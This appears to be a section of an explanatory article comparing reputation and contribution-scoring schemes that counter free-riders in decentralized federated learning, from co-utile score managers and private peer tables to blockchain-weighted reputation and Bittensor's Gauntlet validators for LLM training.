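When the participants are organisations, ordinary vetting is mostly enough to stop one party from joining under several identities. The FPPDL paper, which is aimed at such participants, favours a permissioned ledger for a stable group. A hospital can't easily pose as eight hospitals, although a company might enrol eight subsidiaries. Someone therefore has to decide who may join, and the others have to trust that decision. This still requires less trust than a server does, since the gatekeeper never handles an update and has nothing to do once training begins.

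### Scores that other peers keep

If the scores must be public, participants should not keep their own. EigenTrust assigns each user several score managers, other users who calculate and store that user's score. The network picks them by applying hash functions to the user's identifier, and settles disagreements by majority vote. Domingo-Ferrer's team use a similar method in their "co-utile" scheme, meaning one in which following the rules is in each participant's own interest and benefits everyone. The scheme uses a hash of each party's pseudonym to assign it an odd number of managers, at least three.

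The researchers argue that a party can't choose its managers, but whether that is true depends on how the party gets its pseudonym. They allow either a trusted authority to issue the keys or parties to generate their own, as on a blockchain, and derive their pseudonyms from them. In the second case, a cheating party could keep generating keys until the hash selected its own accounts as managers.

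If the cheat controls 10% of the accounts, the chance that at least two of three managers belong to it is about 2.8%. It would need about 36 attempts on average to get this majority, and each attempt takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Adding a random value that nobody can predict when they register would probably prevent this.

The scheme makes newcomers earn their reputations, which range from 0 to 1 and start at 0. In the experiments, the server discarded half of the updates from parties with a reputation of 0, without checking them. Parties also did not pass on updates from anyone whose reputation was much lower than their own, so newcomers had to rely mostly on other parties with low reputations to pass on their updates.

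A good update earns a fixed amount of reputation, which the sender shares equally with the first party that passes it on. A bad update lowers the sender's reputation by the full amount. Whenever someone's reputation rises above 1, the managers divide all reputations by the highest one. A party that stops sending updates therefore gradually loses reputation, although one that sends a plausible replay in every round would not.

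Domingo-Ferrer's team simulated 100 parties for 500 rounds. The 90 good parties always sent good updates, while the 10 bad parties did so only 20% of the time. In round 100, one party from each group switched to the other group's behavior. The formerly good party's reputation took about 160 rounds to fall to the bad parties' average, while the formerly bad party's took about 260 rounds to rise to the good parties' average.

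The team think the slow climb discourages participants from taking new names. It would also be slow for an honest newcomer, given that FPPDL's experiments lasted only 100 rounds. The climb should be faster in a smaller group, because the amount per update is 1 divided by the number of updates the server collects before changing the model. With ten parties it would be 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the simulation.

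The scheme distributes the record-keeping but still relies on one party's judgement. Once the reputations had settled, about 80% of the updates that the server discarded without examining were bad, and the other 20% were good updates that the model lost.

### Trading models with a private table

*A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, Purdue University, 2025) proposes replacing public scores with tables in which each party records its own dealings with the others. The scheme is meant for small devices, which can send only a few models per round and don't have the resources to run a blockchain.

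The table holds three main figures for each peer, all of which start at zero:

- the sharing rate, or how often the peer sent its model when asked
- the request rate, or the share of rounds in which it asked for a model
- trustworthiness, or how often its models survived Multi-Krum, the filter for outliers

When more peers ask for a model than a party can serve, it ranks them by this score:

score = [β × trustworthiness + (1 − β) × (1 − request rate)] × sharing rate

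Suppose β is 0.5 and a peer answers 80% of requests, its models pass the filter 90% of the time, and it asks in 40% of rounds. Its score is (0.45 + 0.30) × 0.8 = 0.60. A peer that never sends anything scores 0, however good its models are. Parties use a similar formula to decide whom to ask. Each party then averages its own model with those that pass the filter, giving more weight to models that are accurate on a sample of its own data.

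Herath's team tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 5 selfish parties out of 20 or 10 out of 50. In each round, every party asked eight others for their models. Honest parties could send five models, while selfish ones sent between none and four, depending on the experiment. In every case the honest parties received more models and ended with higher accuracy. The selfish parties did better the more they sent, as they should under a scheme that rewards sharing. Giving trustworthiness more weight widened the gap between honest and selfish parties in models received.

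The number of models available to share limits how much honest parties can gain from excluding selfish ones. When the five selfish parties in the group of 20 send nothing, the other 15 can send 75 models in response to 160 requests. An even split would give each party 3.75 models. If the selfish parties get none, each honest party receives five, or a third more.

The private table prevents most of the attacks on votes, because no party relies on what another says about a third. A false account therefore can't raise its owner's reputation or lower a rival's. Changing names doesn't help either, because a newcomer's sharing rate is zero, the same as that of a party that always refuses to share. This also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Their best chance is that parties usually receive fewer models than they ask for and can use the spare requests to try someone new.

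But the selfish parties in these tests were the easiest kind to notice, because they withheld their models. A free-rider could instead forward a model it had just received. This takes no training, counts as sharing, and should pass a filter that looks for outliers. Several accounts that send nearly identical models might do even better, because the filter favours models with close neighbours. However, the filter may remove models from the hospital with the rare disease.

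### Reputation that controls the ledger

Blockchain designs move more of the server's work onto the ledger's members. In *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Jin, 2023), blockchain nodes combine the updates so that training doesn't depend on a single server. The thesis also presents a Shapley-value defence, which detected typical free-riding attacks with high precision.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-Assisted Federated Learning* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes T-BFL, a system that bases each party's reputation on the quality of its model, which the other parties can verify. Reputation sets the weight of a party's model when the others combine their updates. It also serves as the party's stake in the ledger and determines how hard it is for the party to add a block of records.

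In tests on three image datasets where some parties were poisoning the model, T-BFL was up to 56.12% more accurate than ordinary blockchain-based training and reached the target accuracy up to 8.6 times as fast. A free-rider's update usually does much less harm than a poisoned one, so ignoring it would recover less accuracy.

Linking reputation to the ledger makes false accounts less useful, since a new account has little influence until it has supplied good models. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because a free-rider whose replay passes the quality check gains more control over the records as well as weight in the model.

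The four schemes divide the server's work differently:

| Scheme | Who judges an update | Who keeps the score | Effect of a low score | Cheats in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDPDDL | Each buyer, on its own data | Each party, privately | Fewer purchases, then removal by vote | Free-riders with random labels or made-up updates |
| Co-utile | One server | Peers chosen by a hash | The server ignores more updates | Parties that often send bad updates |
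| Purdue | Each recipient, with a filter | Each party, privately | Fewer models in return | Parties that send few models or none |
| T-BFL | The sender's peers can verify it | The shared ledger | Less weight in the model and on the ledger | Saboteurs |

### Training language models with strangers

Open networks now use contribution scores to pay strangers for training language models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on Bittensor, a public blockchain. Anyone can register with any hardware and earn tokens that have a market value. Because the network can't vet participants, it has to rely entirely on the scores to identify free-riders.

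Members called validators score the updates in two stages. A quick check filters out parties that are offline, unreliable or out of step with the current model. The validators then measure the model's loss on some text before and after adding a party's update. They compare the results across parties and feed them into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, so one lucky round doesn't change an established rating very much.

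Gauntlet also checks that parties do their own work. Each party must train on its own assigned portion of text, and a real update should lower the loss more on that portion than on other text. A copied or replayed update can't be expected to do the same for the copier's portion. None of the four schemes in the table has such a test.

The check works only if validators can read the text. They can do this when the training data come from the public internet, but not when the data are a hospital's scans. Hospitals could use a similar check only on shared examples, such as FRIDA's canaries.

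The live run in 2025 produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how participants in an open run trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Scoring strangers' updates is therefore practical at a far larger scale than the founding schemes' experiments with digits and photographs.

These networks still rely on their validators, which could favour their own accounts or copy another validator's scores. Bittensor combines the validators' scores according to stake, the tokens each validator holds or others have entrusted to it. Splitting a stake over eight accounts therefore gives an actor no extra influence, unlike in FDPDDL's vote. But an actor who acquires most of the stake can decide everyone's scores with a single account.
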